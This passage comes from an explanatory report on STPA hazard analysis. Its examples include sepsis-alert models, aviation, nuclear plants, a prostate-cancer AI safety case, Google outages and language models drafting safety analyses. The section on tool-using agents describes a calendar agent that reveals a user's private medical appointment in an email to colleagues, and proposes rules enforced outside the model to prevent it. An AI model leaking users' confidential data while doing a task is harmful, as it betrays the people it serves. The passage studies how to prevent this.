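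The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives earlier evidence for this from a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model's first version performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A team that moves a model to a new ward therefore cannot work out its PPV there from the base rate alone and has to measure it. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a single threshold would have meant very different things at different sites.

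Laboratory timing also mattered. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because these scores were unreliable. They had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour, since the model had no usable score for them. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. Counting the excluded patients as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to 0.60 × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 42%. If a laboratory started to return blood counts later, more patients would be excluded, and the published AUC would not reflect it.

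In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

#### Whether the alerts help patients

Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study deaths, and an accurate model does not necessarily help anyone. Other systems show that a warning can help. UC San Diego credits its own sepsis model with a 17% reduction in mortality in its emergency departments. For very small preterm infants, *Vital signs, demographics, and clinical events for low-birth-weight infants* cites evidence that displaying a risk score based on heart rate reduced deaths. This display is the closest precedent for the Dutch program, except that staff could look at the score whenever they chose and did not depend on an alarm.

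Hospitals can also change who receives the alerts. The Colorado Sun (2023) reports that UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, began sending them to intensive-care nurses in a remote centre instead of bedside staff. Each remote nurse watches up to 500 patients and can open a patient's chart when an alert arrives. This change spares bedside staff many false alarms, but it also adds a controller to the control structure and a new UCA, "The remote nurse does not pass on an alert while the patient has sepsis".

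There is less evidence for the last link in the constructed sequence, where staff ignore a true alert. The Michigan studies counted alerts and reported nurses' complaints, but did not observe anyone dismissing a true alert because of earlier false ones. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a study of another system, TREWS, that offers more direct evidence. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner than those whose alert was dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, although clinicians may still have been quicker to confirm the obvious cases. The study shows that true alerts do go unanswered and that treatment is later when they do, but not how many of the clinicians ignored alerts because of earlier false alarms.

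## Turning scenarios into requirements, monitoring and risk estimates

Identifying a loss scenario helps prevent losses only if somebody then changes the design, the procedures or what the organisation checks. The neonatal ward's late readings, which arrived in four-hour batches after an update, are a good example because the cause is simple and the possible remedies differ a lot in strength.

### One scenario, followed to a requirement

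The numbers in this chain are illustrative, and the ward's doctors would have to set the real ones.

| Entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: An infant dies or suffers lasting injury |
| Hazard | H-1: The ward leaves an infant with sepsis untreated for more than TBD hours [L-1] |
| Unsafe control action | UCA-1: The program does not send an alert while an infant is developing sepsis [H-1] |
| Loss scenario | LS-1: The latest readings have not arrived, so the program scores readings from before the infant fell ill [UCA-1] |
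| Requirement | R-1: When the newest reading is more than 10 minutes old, the program must withdraw its score and tell the nurse within one minute [LS-1] |
| Test case | T-1: Testers cut off one infant's readings and check that the notice appears between the 10th and 11th minute [R-1] |
| Assumption to monitor | A-1: The records system delivers readings within 10 minutes. The program logs every delay, and the records team investigates if more than one reading in 1,000 is late [R-1] |

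A programmer who finds R-1 inconvenient can use the bracketed references to trace it back to the loss it is meant to prevent, the death of an infant. A hospital that replaces its records system can also use them to find which tests it has to repeat.

Turning the UCA into a requirement takes the most judgement. Inverting UCA-1 as in the *STPA Handbook* gives "The program must send an alert while an infant is developing sepsis". Engineers can require a brake computer to meet such a constraint, but a trained model will always miss some cases. The team can keep the constraint as a goal for the ward and divide the work of meeting it. The software is given requirements that it can always meet, such as R-1. The model is given a statistical requirement, such as catching a minimum share of cases, measured on this ward's own infants. Nurses are responsible for catching the cases that the model misses,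 so their routine checks must not depend on the score.

A test case has to reproduce the context as well as the action. T-1 therefore needs a running copy of the records system, not stored data. It also needs a companion test with a delay of nine minutes, in which no notice should appear. Without this second test, the remedy could add false notices to a ward that already has too many false alerts.

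### Which remedy to try first

Safety engineers prefer remedies that depend least on somebody reacting correctly. In their MIT thesis, Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with a helicopter that loses its tail rotor. A design with two main rotors on one shaft has no tail rotor to lose, which is better than any warning light or pilot training. For the late readings, the order might look like this:

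| Preference | Remedy | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the hazard or its cause | The program reads the bedside monitor directly | The new connection |
| 2. Prevent the UCA | The hospital blocks any update that delays readings by more than 10 minutes | A realistic test before each update |
| 3. Detect and recover | The program reports that its score is out of date, and the nurse examines the infant | A nurse who is free to come |
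| 4. Train people | Nurses learn to compare the time of the reading with the clock | Memory, on a busy night |

A ward that treats very premature infants cannot remove sepsis, so the measure in the top row removes the cause of the scenario instead. R-1 is only the third choice, so the team should ask for the direct connection first and perhaps keep R-1 in case that connection fails.

Every remedy also changes the control structure, so the analysts have to examine the remedy too. The handbook gives an example from TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. This advice could distract a crew during take-off, so the designers let pilots switch it off. That created a new scenario, in which a pilot leaves it off, and a new assumption, that pilots use the switch only during take-off and certain landings.

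### Rules for an agent that uses tools

R-1 is easy to enforce because ordinary code can compare two times. A language-model agent is harder to constrain because it plans its own steps and calls tools such as a calendar or an email program. Instructing it to keep secrets makes leaks rarer but doesn't rule them out. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose deriving rules for such agents with an adapted STPA and enforcing them outside the model.

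Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change events and send email. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

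The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt news, so the losses are a leak and a late notice. From these, Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements and then restate them as rules that a program can check:

- An email must leave out everything that is private to its recipient. Event details are private to anyone not attending, and so is anything derived from them, unless the user confirms otherwise.
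- Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

In STPA's terms, the privacy rule forbids taking an action in the wrong context, and the notification rule forbids withholding an action. Neither rule depends on the model recognizing that a medical appointment is sensitive.

A separate component would intercept each tool call before it takes effect. Depending on the rules, it would allow the call, block it, require a further call or prompt the user for a decision. It would need labels showing what each tool can do, whether the data is confidential and whether the source is trustworthy. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, makes these labels optional, and Doshi and colleagues would make them compulsory.

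They tested the idea on a formal model, not on a working agent. The model described the tools, data and rules in the Alloy language, whose analyser searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found a leak when the rules were left out and found none when they were included. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting and telling the attendees. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent for these tools, but it does not cover wrong labels, and the component that would intercept a real agent's calls is still to come.

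The rules can also conflict. The strictest policy that Doshi and colleagues mention blocks all email once the agent has read the calendar. But every change requires an email, so the agent could then not reschedule anything. They suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, which seems more workable. Their version of STPA also lacks a control structure and a list of UCAs. They mention that the agent might move a high-priority meeting by mistake, but neither rule would prevent this because the mistake doesn't reveal any secrets from the calendar.

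### Watching the assumptions

Requirements depend on assumptions about the world, which can become false even if the system doesn't change. TCAS had to protect two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots because its designers assumed that airliners fly at no more than 600. A faster airliner would make that assumption false without any fault in TCAS. In the handbook, a *leading indicator* is a sign that an assumption is weakening. The handbook recommends deriving these indicators from the system's own hazards, control structure and scenarios. General measures, such as a company's maintenance backlog, have not worked well.

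The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, involved assumptions that somebody could have checked. The designers of the control structure expected two air traffic controllers to be on duty, pilots to obey TCAS if it contradicted the controller, and airlines to train them to do so. At the Swiss centre responsible for the two aircraft, one controller had been working alone at night for some time. The airline involved had long failed to provide the training, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking.

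Noticing a sign is not enough if nobody connects it to the decision that depends on it. The handbook describes a chemical company that judged a catalyst to be inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. Engineers designing a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant had a serious accident too. Each assumption therefore needs a threshold, a person who checks it and a response agreed in advance. For the sepsis program, two further entries might be:

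| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis is about as common as it was when the model team set the alert threshold | Alerts per infant, or the share that prove true, leave an agreed range | The model team resets the threshold, or management pauses the alerts |
| Nurses feel free to overrule an alert | Staff almost never overrule one, or say in interviews that they dare not | Management changes the rule or the workload |

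With AI components, it helps to choose signs that appear before the true outcome is known. Blood cultures take time, so the share of alerts that prove true is known only later, while the number of alerts per infant is available the same day. The team should also record any hazard that occurs without causing harm. If the engineers thought they had prevented it, their analysis has a gap, and the handbook recommends both fixing the fault and reviewing the process that left the gap.

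### A prostate-cancer program in UK hospitals

Installing an approved product in a hospital tests many of its maker's assumptions at once. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, looked for new hazards when three NHS trusts tried out Paige Prostate, a program that marks suspected cancer on biopsy images and grades it. They used SHARD, the guide-word method from the mammography study, rather than STPA, and presented the results as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place.

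The team mapped the routes a biopsy takes from the patient to the final report and the data takes between the hospital's computers. They applied SHARD's guide words along these routes and identified eight hazards, ranging from a missed cancer on a slide to a delayed result. They then compared these with the hazard log the maker had kept during development.

One difference was that the hospital's software removed patients' identities before sending slides to the program, to protect their privacy, and matched the results to patients afterwards. This extra step could attach a correct result to the wrong patient. To guard against this, the hospital's IT staff uniquely linked each patient's record to that patient's results. Jia and colleagues judged that this safeguard roughly offset the risk added by the extra step.

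Another difference came from the display. The program marks the one spot most likely to be cancer. In an earlier study, a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer on a slide. The program also reported cancer but marked a benign spot, so the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. The version in the UK hospitals adds a map of all suspicious tissue. On one patient's slide, it again marked a benign spot, but the map included the real tumour, which was 0.6 mm long, along with some healthy tissue.

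The team rated the severity of a misplaced mark as negligible because pathologists in the trial had looked beyond it, but said they would have to revise this rating if pathologists became less vigilant. STPA's worst-case rule would lead to a higher rating, since the earlier misdiagnosis shows the harm that can result. The rating scale is also flawed. A missed cancer, with low probability and a severity of "death or permanent harm", is rated a moderate risk, which the scale defines as a possible non-serious injury.

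Jia and colleagues conclude that they found hazards that developers could not have identified. Their comparison supports a weaker claim, because four of the eight hazards are more precise versions of a general entry in the maker's log. The added precision is still useful, since a hospital can train pathologists to expect a map that marks too much tissue. The safety case is also incomplete, because its lowest-level claims still lack evidence and the team left designing a monitoring system and studying over-reliance for later. Two of the seven authors worked for the program's maker.

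The program already hides its answer until the pathologist clicks a button, so the hospital could log how long pathologists study a slide before they click and use that time as a leading indicator. If the time shrank month by month, the independent check would be weakening, even if no diagnosis had yet gone wrong.

### Why STPA gives no probabilities

Jia and colleagues had no operating data, so they could rate their hazards only as low, medium or high. STPA does not require even these ratings, and none of its steps estimates how often a scenario will occur. The handbook gives several reasons for this. Nobody can know the probability of a hazard before there is a design, and software has no wear rate from which to calculate a probability. People are also poor at judging rare events, and on real projects they have dismissed reasonable scenarios as too unlikely to matter.

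Estimates can be far off, as an example from Gregorian and Yoo shows. Boeing predicted 10 million flight hours between failures of the 787's new batteries, but two caught fire within the first 52,000 hours, or one every 26,000, about 385 times as often as predicted. A similar problem arises with new AI components. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that aviation regulators saw STPA as an option for technologies whose failure rates can't be calculated before they enter service because they have no record.

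The argument for estimating probabilities is mainly financial. Koivisto points out that the owner of an old nuclear plant can't fix every scenario and needs to know which repair reduces the risk most. A team that fixes 20 out of 100 scenarios without estimating probabilities has still ranked them, and an explicit estimate would at least be open to challenge.

A reasonable compromise is to estimate only what can be counted. Weather records show how often it snows, and the hospital's logs show how often readings arrive late. A trained model's error rate is also usable if it was measured in the relevant context. Without that measurement, the team should write "unknown" and still treat the scenario as possible, rather than make up a small number and use it to drop the scenario.

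### Two safeguards in the same snow

Even correct numbers can mislead when an analyst multiplies them. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in front of a self-driving test car 12 times a year. The car's software should brake, and if it doesn't, the safety driver should. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the expected number of collisions is

12 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.12 a year

or about one every eight years. But if the driver fails half the time once the software has failed, it is

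12 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.6 a year

or one every 20 months, five times as many.

A shared context can cause this even if the driver isn't relying on the software. Suppose it is snowing during one in five of these events, and each safeguard independently fails half the time in snow and never fails otherwise. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as before. But both fail together in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 of the events, which gives 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 expected joint failures.

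Separate tests of the software and the driver would each give 10% and would not show the difference. To see it, the analyst has to examine the software and driver together or measure each one in snow. Doing so also helps identify the remedy. In this example every collision happens in snow, so keeping the cars in the garage on snowy days would prevent them all.

Engineers have made the same mistake in practice with better-known equipment. According to the handbook, the Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer had redundant parts that shared a failure mode. Tests had shown years before the fatal Challenger launch that two of the space shuttle's seals were not independent, but the database used for the launch decision never recorded this.

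Risk analysts already have ways to model this problem. Loviisa's risk model, for example, has two entries for the operator's failure to connect an external water supply, one as an ordinary error and one as a result of the initiating event. STPA can also help analysts find contexts that two safeguards share, including those in which neither safeguard is broken.

### Ranking without a failure rate

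Ranking scenarios by the losses they lead to doesn't narrow the list much when most scenarios lead to the same serious loss.

Gregorian and Yoo score each scenario by the strength of the available remedies instead of its probability. A remedy that reduces the problem by design scores 3, one that detects it and responds scores 2, and training scores 1. Each kind counts only once, so the highest total is 6. Scenarios that the team can eliminate fall outside the scale. A manager can use the score to see where protection is weakest, which is more useful than a guess at frequency. However, detection plus training scores 3, the same as a design change, although both may depend on the same tired operator. The thesis then pairs each score with a probability category to satisfy a US military standard, so that a 6 counts as "improbable". Nothing in the method supports this pairing, which reintroduces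 the guess that the score was meant to replace.

Koivisto mentions a cruder option, *risk priority numbers*, which Berger's team used in an STPA of a nuclear plant's feedwater system. The analyst usually rates severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings. A rare death can then score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, the same as a frequent nuisance at 2 × 5 × 5, so analysts should check the severity rating as well as the score.

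The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the US nuclear industry, has analysts assume that the whole digital system has failed instead of estimating how often its software will fail. They then use the plant's existing risk model to calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. If the increase is more than one case per 1,000 years, the engineers must change the design. Smaller increases fall into four bands, and higher bands require stronger controls on each STPA scenario.

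This method calculates only what the data can support and doesn't assign the software a failure rate. A hospital could similarly estimate how many infants would be treated late if the sepsis program gave no alerts for a month. It should make the same estimate for a month of constant false alerts, since a system that sends wrong commands can do more harm than one that sends none.

### HAZCADS: unsafe control actions in a fault tree

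A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to the failures that could produce it. A *cut set* is a minimal combination of failures that is enough to cause the event. Traditional trees include hardware failures such as broken pumps and stuck valves, but seldom include a controller sending the wrong command. To add these commands with HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems), developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, analysts carry out the first three steps of STPA, then insert the UCAs into the plant's fault tree alongside the hardware failures.

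*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) demonstrates this on an invented but realistic system that feeds water to two steam generators. Either generator alone can cool the reactor, so the unwanted event is the loss of both.

| What the cut set contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 |
| Hardware failures and UCAs | 120 |
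| UCAs only | 100 |
| Total | 256 |

The 36 were the only ones in the ordinary fault tree. The figures are what one would get if six hardware failures and ten UCAs could each disable a generator, which would give 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of hardware failures, 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 mixed pairs and 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of UCAs. The count is a poor measure of risk, because splitting each UCA into two would make the total much larger without making the plant more dangerous.

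The 100 combinations without any hardware failure are the important result, but they also need the most care. If both generators run the same software, one flaw could cause the same unsafe action in both, and what looks like two events would really be one. The tree alone can't show this because HAZCADS leaves the causes of each UCA for later analysis. Williams and Clark judge the cut sets qualitatively, without assigning probabilities.

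They also found that eight of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the cut sets, and suggest concentrating security work on the other ten. That is sensible for this one event, but a plant would have to check that the eight play no part in its other hazards before neglecting them.

### What Loviisa's two analyses found

Koivisto compared the STPA of Loviisa's backup cooling system with the plant's existing risk model. That model drew on a component-by-component analysis of 40 ways 27 components could fail, and on four operator errors. The STPA found all 40 failures and scenarios similar to the four errors.

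| | STPA | Existing risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Component failures | All 40, if the analyst words the scenarios to name single parts | All 40, with less effort |
| Operator errors | Separate accounts of why an operator might act wrongly | Four errors, without the detail of how each arises |
| Overview | One diagram of who controls what, drawn from many documents | A fault tree of the system's failure |
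| Size of the risk | None | Probabilities, and measures of how much each component matters |

The STPA and the risk model differed most in how they treated operators. The risk model has a single entry, with one probability, for an operator who doesn't recognize the need for the backup system or fails to operate it. The STPA distinguishes between wrong instructions, a misunderstanding of the situation, and a flooded or radioactive room that the operator cannot enter, which all call for different fixes. Making this distinction in the risk model might also improve the risk estimates, because human error is a major source of uncertainty in Loviisa's results. But the plant's analysts have kept this part of the model simple so that they can maintain it.

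Koivisto reports no component failure that the plant's analysts had missed, and concludes that the benefit for the risk model did not justify the extra time. The experts consulted valued the control diagram most, because it gave people from different disciplines something to discuss and often revealed a hazardous interaction directly. Koivisto did both the STPA and the comparison, so the match with all 40 known failures is weaker evidence than it would be if the analyst had never seen the list.

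The choice of system also favoured the older methods. The backup cooling has few parts and no automatic control, and people operate it almost entirely by hand. Engineers had also been refining the plant's risk model since the 1980s. Koivisto expects STPA to become more useful as nuclear plants come to depend more on software.

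## Staffing and checking the analysis, with and without language models

Koivisto concluded that the benefit of STPA to Loviisa's risk model did not justify the time it took. This may not be true elsewhere, because the time needed depends on who does the analysis, how well they know the method and how much of the system they cover.

### Who should take part

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides competence in safety engineering into five kinds: knowledge of the technology, knowledge of the standards, experience of how systems fail in service, understanding of the place of use, and judgement of risk. Hardly anyone has all five, so a team has to combine them. For the neonatal sepsis program, a developer would know the model, a nurse would know the ward, and a safety engineer would know the standards. Someone who has investigated incidents at other hospitals would know how alarms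 go wrong in practice. The team also needs a manager with the authority to change the program or the ward's rules, or the team's requirements may not be acted on.

At least one team member has to know STPA well. Thomas writes that people become proficient through training and practice with a qualified instructor, and Google's experience suggests that a course alone is not enough. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes several attempts to teach STPA since 2021. Engineers found the Mars Polar Lander example interesting but did not see how it applied to their software, so the instructors switched to examples from Google. In a two-day workshop on control structures, seven participants each modelled a different system. The instructors struggled to learn enough about each system to help, and they found it very hard to teach participants how to choose the right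 level of detail.

A later three-day workshop covered the whole method, but only about half the people who registered came, and most of those did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google is now building a course of short recordings with homework, so that engineers apply each step to their own system before an expert joins them. These admissions are more believable because Holthaus is promoting STPA. An organisation new to the method should therefore budget for an experienced facilitator on its first analysis. A half-day class, such as the public one in *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, 2026), can introduce the ideas but leaves little time for practice.

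### How long an analysis takes

Most of the available figures also come from Google, in three accounts. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes analyses of some of the company's most complex systems. The podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* covers a small program that had not yet been built. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) applies the method to a team that selects training material about generative AI.

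| Subject | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complex production systems | "Engineer-weeks" for each analysis | Hundreds of scenarios in total |
| Software that adds road closures to Google Maps | 27 hours in total, shared by five engineers | Seven design flaws, from about 20% of the control structure |
| Training team | About 50 hours in total: three people, an hour a week for four months | Unclear goals and weak feedback, in an analysis that was "not exhaustive" |

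The road-closure software shows why an early analysis can take little time. The program was designed to compare each new file of closures with the previous one and add any differences to the map. If adding a closure failed, the next comparison would show no difference, so the closure would never appear and Google Maps might send drivers across a parade. The design used the previous file as its process model of the map, although the two could differ. The team found three flaws in the first 90 minutes. The 27 hours include the repairs, because the engineers only had to rewrite a design document.

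Theo Klein, one of the Google engineers in the episode, says they rarely finish an STPA because they find so much in the first fifth. They then choose what to fix by the number of ways a scenario could occur and the cost of preventing it. This makes sense for a team that wants fewer outages, since every flaw it finds helps, but it is not enough for a team that has to argue that a system is safe, because a fatal scenario may be in the part nobody examined. A team that stops early should at least state which control actions it left out.

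These figures come from people who want others to adopt STPA, and they don't include analyses that found nothing. They also mostly cover software whose experts work in the same company. An AI system that affects patients or benefit claimants needs extra time for consultation. For the insulin program alone, Rismani and colleagues held meetings over eight months.

### Why two teams produce different analyses

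Siddique argues that five experienced engineers would build five different fault trees of the same system, because they would divide it differently, choose different levels of detail and draw on different experience. Differences in STPA can grow from step to step. The choice of boundary affects what counts as a hazard, and the control diagram determines which actions the team examines. In a small example of this from the Veterans Affairs work, analysts listed alerts as information in one document and as a control action in another.

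Experiments with language models help show where such differences start. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five models analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. For every control action, their software created four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action (UCA). The model had to fill each slot or explain why it did not apply. Even so, the average number of UCAs per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4.

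With four slots per control action, it takes at least 46 control actions to produce 183 UCAs, but as few as 12 to produce 45. Much of this difference probably arose when the models drew their own control structures, before they wrote any UCAs. Repeating the analysis with the same model usually changed the number of UCAs very little, so an analyst can be consistent and still miss most of what another would find.

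Measuring agreement is difficult too. The first version of the software matched entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The next version compared words using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = words in both entries ÷ words in either entry

"The nurse does not pass on the alert" and "The nurse fails to forward the alarm" describe the same failure, but without filler words they share only one word out of six, a similarity of about 0.17. The software required 0.4 for a match, so it would treat them as different findings. When Tetteh and colleagues instead compared meanings, using a model that represents sentences as numbers, the match rate for most kinds of entry rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. These figures measure agreement between models, but people comparing two human analyses face the same problem and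 should agree on names before counting matches.

Fixed syntax removes many differences in wording and makes gaps easier to see, but it does not help a team think of a context it has overlooked. Stakeholder review can settle factual differences, for example when one team's diagram shows that nurses can overrule an alert and the other team's shows that they can't. Agreeing on one control structure at the start also brings the results closer together, but both teams will then share any omissions in it.

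For a check on coverage, the second team should work independently and draw its own diagram. Suppose team A finds 40 scenarios, team B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Team B found half of team A's scenarios, so it may have found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 scenarios, leaving about ten undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the teams are independent and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. Some are hard for everyone to find, so the true number is probably higher.

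### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer cannot tell from the document whether an analysis is complete, but can see several faults in it. One of the most serious is a scenario that ends with human error and does not explain it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 incident at Google involving software that reduces a service's share of computing capacity if the service does not use it all. The software received a usage figure for one service that was far too low and calculated a cut from it. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a notice that a cut was pending, and the cut caused a major outage. A scenario that ended with "the engineers did not stop the cut" would be true but useless, because it would leave out the missing notice.

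| Visible fault | Why it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A UCA has no context | Nobody can tell when the action is dangerous | A condition under which the same action would be safe |
| A scenario ends with human error | The only remedy it suggests is more care or training | What the person knew, and what they had time to do |
| Something breaks in every scenario | The team may have done a failure analysis in STPA's format | A scenario like the ferry's, in which every part works |
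| Nobody from the place of use took part | The contexts probably come from manuals | The roles of those consulted, and what each of them changed |
| A control action has no feedback | The controller may be acting blind | How the controller learns what its action did |
| A UCA type is marked "not applicable" without a reason | The team may have skipped it | The reason |
| A loss has no hazard, or a scenario has no UCA or other source | The team cannot trace its requirements | The missing link |
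| The totals don't add up | The team may have lost entries or counted them twice | A recount, as for the Aerospace Corporation's scenarios |

Software can make some of these checks. Tetteh and colleagues' program flags missing links, standards it cannot verify and vague words such as "adequate" or "timely". But it cannot check whether a context is the right one. The insulin table with 72 cells could have passed every formal check and still left out exercise. Reviewers should therefore pick one control action and write their own UCAs for it before they read the team's. If they find an important context that the team missed, the team has probably missed others too.

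The handbook by Leveson and Thomas remains the main guide to STPA. SAE International's J3187 is a recommended practice for applying STPA to safety-critical systems in road vehicles, and PHASE adapts the method to AI. Guidance on software that helps with the analysis is less developed. The functional-safety standards ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 include rules for qualifying software tools. Siddique objects that these rules cover whether a tool gives correct output but not the harm it can do by changing how engineers think.

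### Drafting with a language model

Language models can draft every step of an STPA. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) demonstrate this in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, where they use GPT-4o to analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They gave the model a description of the assistant and asked for stakeholders, including indirect ones such as local businesses. The model then suggested what each stakeholder values, the corresponding losses and the hazards that could lead to them. This produced 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model merged the hazards into 50.

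The list includes hazards that the researchers say they would not have anticipated, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. But people have to edit such a draft. The trail entry combines two hazards, since protecting a nesting site and keeping a hiker out of a storm require different information. Another entry, that the system lacks a central dashboard, describes a missing solution, which is not a hazard by the handbook's tests. Even the merged list is five times as long as the handbook's upper limit of about ten hazards. Spending one minute on each of the original 1,159 would take more than 19 hours, so most of the work is now reading hazards rather than writing them.

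In the later steps, the researchers designed controls for only three hazards and examined only one control action, in which data scientists change the model or its instructions. One UCA was a premature upgrade without thorough analysis. A more useful version would be "The data scientists switch to a new model while it misreads the database's closure notices". The exercise also showed that nothing in the researchers' own design ensured that anybody would look at the new monitoring dashboard. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a person to check each month that the operator was still doing the job.

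Hong and colleagues argue for this using one worked example and don't compare the results with an expert's analysis. Their strongest point is that developers of everyday software seldom do any hazard analysis, so without a rough draft from a model they would often have none.

### How model output compares with expert work

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand with published expert analyses. They tried a single request, repeated requests during the analysis, and a two-way exchange with experts throughout. They found that ChatGPT was not reliable enough alone, but that with more interaction, experts using it might outperform experts working without it. Instructions specific to STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive.

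The comparison covered only UCAs, not loss scenarios. The expert baseline was also weak in places, so outperforming it is a modest achievement. For example, one entry for the emergency brake lists braking for too long or too short a time as a cause of a hazard, but gives no context.

Other comparisons vary in what they measure:

- Siddique cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the UCAs that ChatGPT-4 wrote.
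- Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report a high degree of accuracy when models completed STPA tasks, tested on analyses by engineers and researchers.
- *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) compares extracted STPA entries with reference answers. As the number of extraction queries rose, a smaller share of the results was correct. Further queries that checked each entry removed some of the false ones.
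- Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested a related kind of hazard analysis on a manufacturing system. Its model-assisted process gave better results than an ordinary language model and took experts less time than a workshop, but it was less complete than the experts' own analysis.

The results differ partly because some of the tasks are harder. Completing an expert's control structure is easier than drawing one from scratch, and extracting hazards from a document is easier than noticing what the document leaves out. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4o, so these error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Noticing omissions will probably remain harder than extracting what a document contains, even as models improve.

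### An STPA of the analysis tool

A program that drafts a safety analysis can contribute to an accident. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to such programs, which they call "meta-STPA". In their control structure, the controllers are the language model, the automatic checks, the software that compares models, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. The dangers they found include a report that goes out with unresolved errors, results attributed to the wrong version of a model, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

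They used these to derive eight rules for running the program, such as logging every call to the model and blocking the release of a report that fails its checks. Another 21 rules cover the content of the analysis. For example, the model must not invent standards, and every constraint must be testable.

The researchers tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations or missing UCA types, and graded each answer from 0 to 2. The 21 content rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. This is good evidence that specific instructions work better than general ones, but it does not show that the resulting analyses find more real hazards, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the grading scheme. They acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have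 scored the output.

They also tested whether models would arrive at the eight operating rules by analysing a description of the program. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. The stronger models probably noticed more, but the scoring searched for key phrases, which favours longer answers. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 248 UCAs and GPT-4o wrote 48.

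None of the eight operating rules deals with an engineer who reads a plausible draft and stops looking for what it omits. Two of the content rules have the model invite corrections, but the engineer has read the draft by then. Siddique calls this narrowing of the engineer's search the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four mechanisms: the draft suggests which kinds of hazard are relevant, checking it takes time away from searching for others, engineers doubt a hazard that the model did not list, and managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

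Suppose a person working alone would find 60% of the hazards and a model 50%. If they work independently, the expected share that at least one of them finds is

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

Now suppose the person reads the model's draft first, and each of the first three mechanisms leaves them with 80% of their remaining ability to find hazards. That ability falls to 0.6 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.31, and the combined share to

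1 − 0.69 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65

That is only slightly better than the person alone. These numbers are illustrative, and Siddique's theory also relies on estimates, such as engineers spending 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft. Most of the evidence comes from other work. In one experiment Siddique cites, with 758 consultants, AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

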